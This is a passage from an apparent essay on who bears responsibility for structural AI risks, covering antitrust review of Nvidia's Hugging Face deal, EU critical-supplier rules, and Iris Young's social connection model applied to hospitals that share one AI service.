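The HHI would show none of this, because Nvidia mainly sells chips and Hugging Face hosts models, so the purchase would leave the shares in both markets unchanged. It is more useful to ask whether the deal would let Nvidia capture a fundamental distribution point for AI, as US Department of Justice officials have done, according to NDTV's *Exclusive-US DOJ is inquiring about Nvidia's purchase of Hugging Face, sources say*. Such inquiries are routine and may lead to nothing. As of December 4, 2026, the companies still expected to complete the deal in the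 first half of 2027 if regulators approve it, according to EconoTimes' *Nvidia Still Targets First-Half 2027 Close for Hugging Face Deal* (2026).

### Who has to act on the verdict

Sometimes people evaluate a structure and go no further, perhaps because a network has no single recipient for a demand. In 2024 the UK's competition regulator described an "interconnected web" of more than 90 partnerships and investments involving Google, Apple, Microsoft, Meta, Amazon and Nvidia, and listed ways it could harm competition. Kirkwood (2025), in *Nvidia is Building a Shield of Concentrated Power*, notes that the regulator had not formally acted on this by December 2025, and that efforts against Nvidia by authorities in several countries had largely stalled.

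Merger law already turns judgments about structures into duties for particular companies and officials, although it protects competition and not safety. American law prohibits a purchase that may substantially reduce competition. The companies in a large deal must notify the government and wait before completing it, and the government can ask a court to block it. If Nvidia were the buyer, the government would have to show only that the market would probably work worse afterwards, not that Nvidia had done anything wrong.

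European banking law comes closer to safety. Under the EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act, financial regulators can designate a technology supplier as critical, based partly on how many financial firms rely on it and how hard it would be to replace. They can then inspect it and recommend changes. The first list, in November 2025, included the cloud businesses of Amazon and Google. Being listed gives a supplier new duties but doesn't imply that it did anything wrong. A similar law for health care could cover the AI service that all three hospitals use.

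Until such a law exists, somebody has to push for it. Young's theory is more helpful for this than the previous section's grounds for allocating duties, which mostly apply when someone could have prevented a particular harm. Young thinks that everyone whose actions contribute to an unjust structure shares a responsibility to change it. This responsibility is forward-looking and involves no blame, and people can fulfill it only by acting together. She proposed four considerations for deciding who should do what. According to the Carnegie Council's summary of one of her talks, they help people decide where to put their energies, since nobody can work on everything.

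The first is *power* to influence the structure, and in the city the AI provider and the health ministry have the most. *Privilege* means benefiting from the arrangement, as the provider does when it sells to all three hospitals. *Interest* means having a stake in change. Patients and doctors have the strongest interest, as garment workers do in Young's example, and she thinks victims share the responsibility too. *Collective ability* belongs to people who are already organized. A hospital association that meets every month could arrange a shared backup service much sooner than three hospitals that had never spoken.

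Young writes about injustice, and the city's problem is mainly one of safety, but the same considerations seem to apply. They also avoid a practical problem with blame. Young observes that people who feel accused tend to defend themselves and blame someone else, which is easy in a long supply chain. The hospitals may be more willing to pay for a backup if nobody says they were careless.

Gunnemyr, in *Why the Social Connection Model Fails*, disputes Young's idea that responsibility for an injustice depends on taking part in it. He imagines people who have no involvement in child prostitution but have an opportunity to change the conditions that lead to it, and who seem to have a responsibility to use it. Taking part isn't always enough either, because a participant may have an excuse or more important obligations. Gunnemyr suggests that taking part seems to matter because most participants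 also meet some other condition, such as benefiting from the injustice, helping to cause it or being able to reduce it. This seems right. A government whose country has no AI industry could still help negotiate a treaty on testing models, and on Gunnemyr's view it can't decline just because it had no part in the problem.

Even if Gunnemyr is right, Young leaves people so much freedom in how and when to meet their responsibility that it is hard to say anyone has failed to meet it by a given date. Everyone could wait for someone else to act, like the engineers Widder and Nafus interviewed. Shared responsibility works best as a reason to create specific duties, such as a rule that the hospital association must arrange a backup by June.

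### When everyone complies

Even if verdicts matter only when someone must act on them, an investigation that skipped the verdict and started with the duty-bearers would fail in the city. The investigator would list everyone's duties, check who had broken one and make that person put things right. This would work for the missed warnings at OpenAI, but in the city the investigator would find that the hospitals, the provider and the ministry had all done what the rules required, and would close the case.

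The rules might even be the cause. Suppose the law requires public hospitals to buy whichever service scores best on an official accuracy test. Every hospital that obeys will choose the same one, and better enforcement will make the city less safe. This is what Young means when she says people contribute to structural injustice precisely because they follow the accepted rules. The American remote-access rule has a similar weakness, because a regulator who checked only each data center's compliance could miss a developer that split its rentals among ten of them.

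So regulators need to look at the whole structure before they can tell which duties are missing. In the city, the missing duties belong to the lawmakers, who should change the purchasing rule, and to whichever body they choose to watch for shared dependence. Neither had broken a duty to the hospitals when the problem arose, at least if nobody could reasonably have foreseen it. It is much harder for them to claim they have broken no duty once somebody has shown them the calculation.

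Some structures would take years to change, whatever laws were passed. If the foundry that makes most AI chips stopped working tomorrow, no government could quickly replace it, because building and equipping a foundry takes a long time. A warning is still useful to people who can't change the structure, because they can prepare for its failure. Hospitals, for example, could make sure that enough of their doctors can still read a scan without AI.
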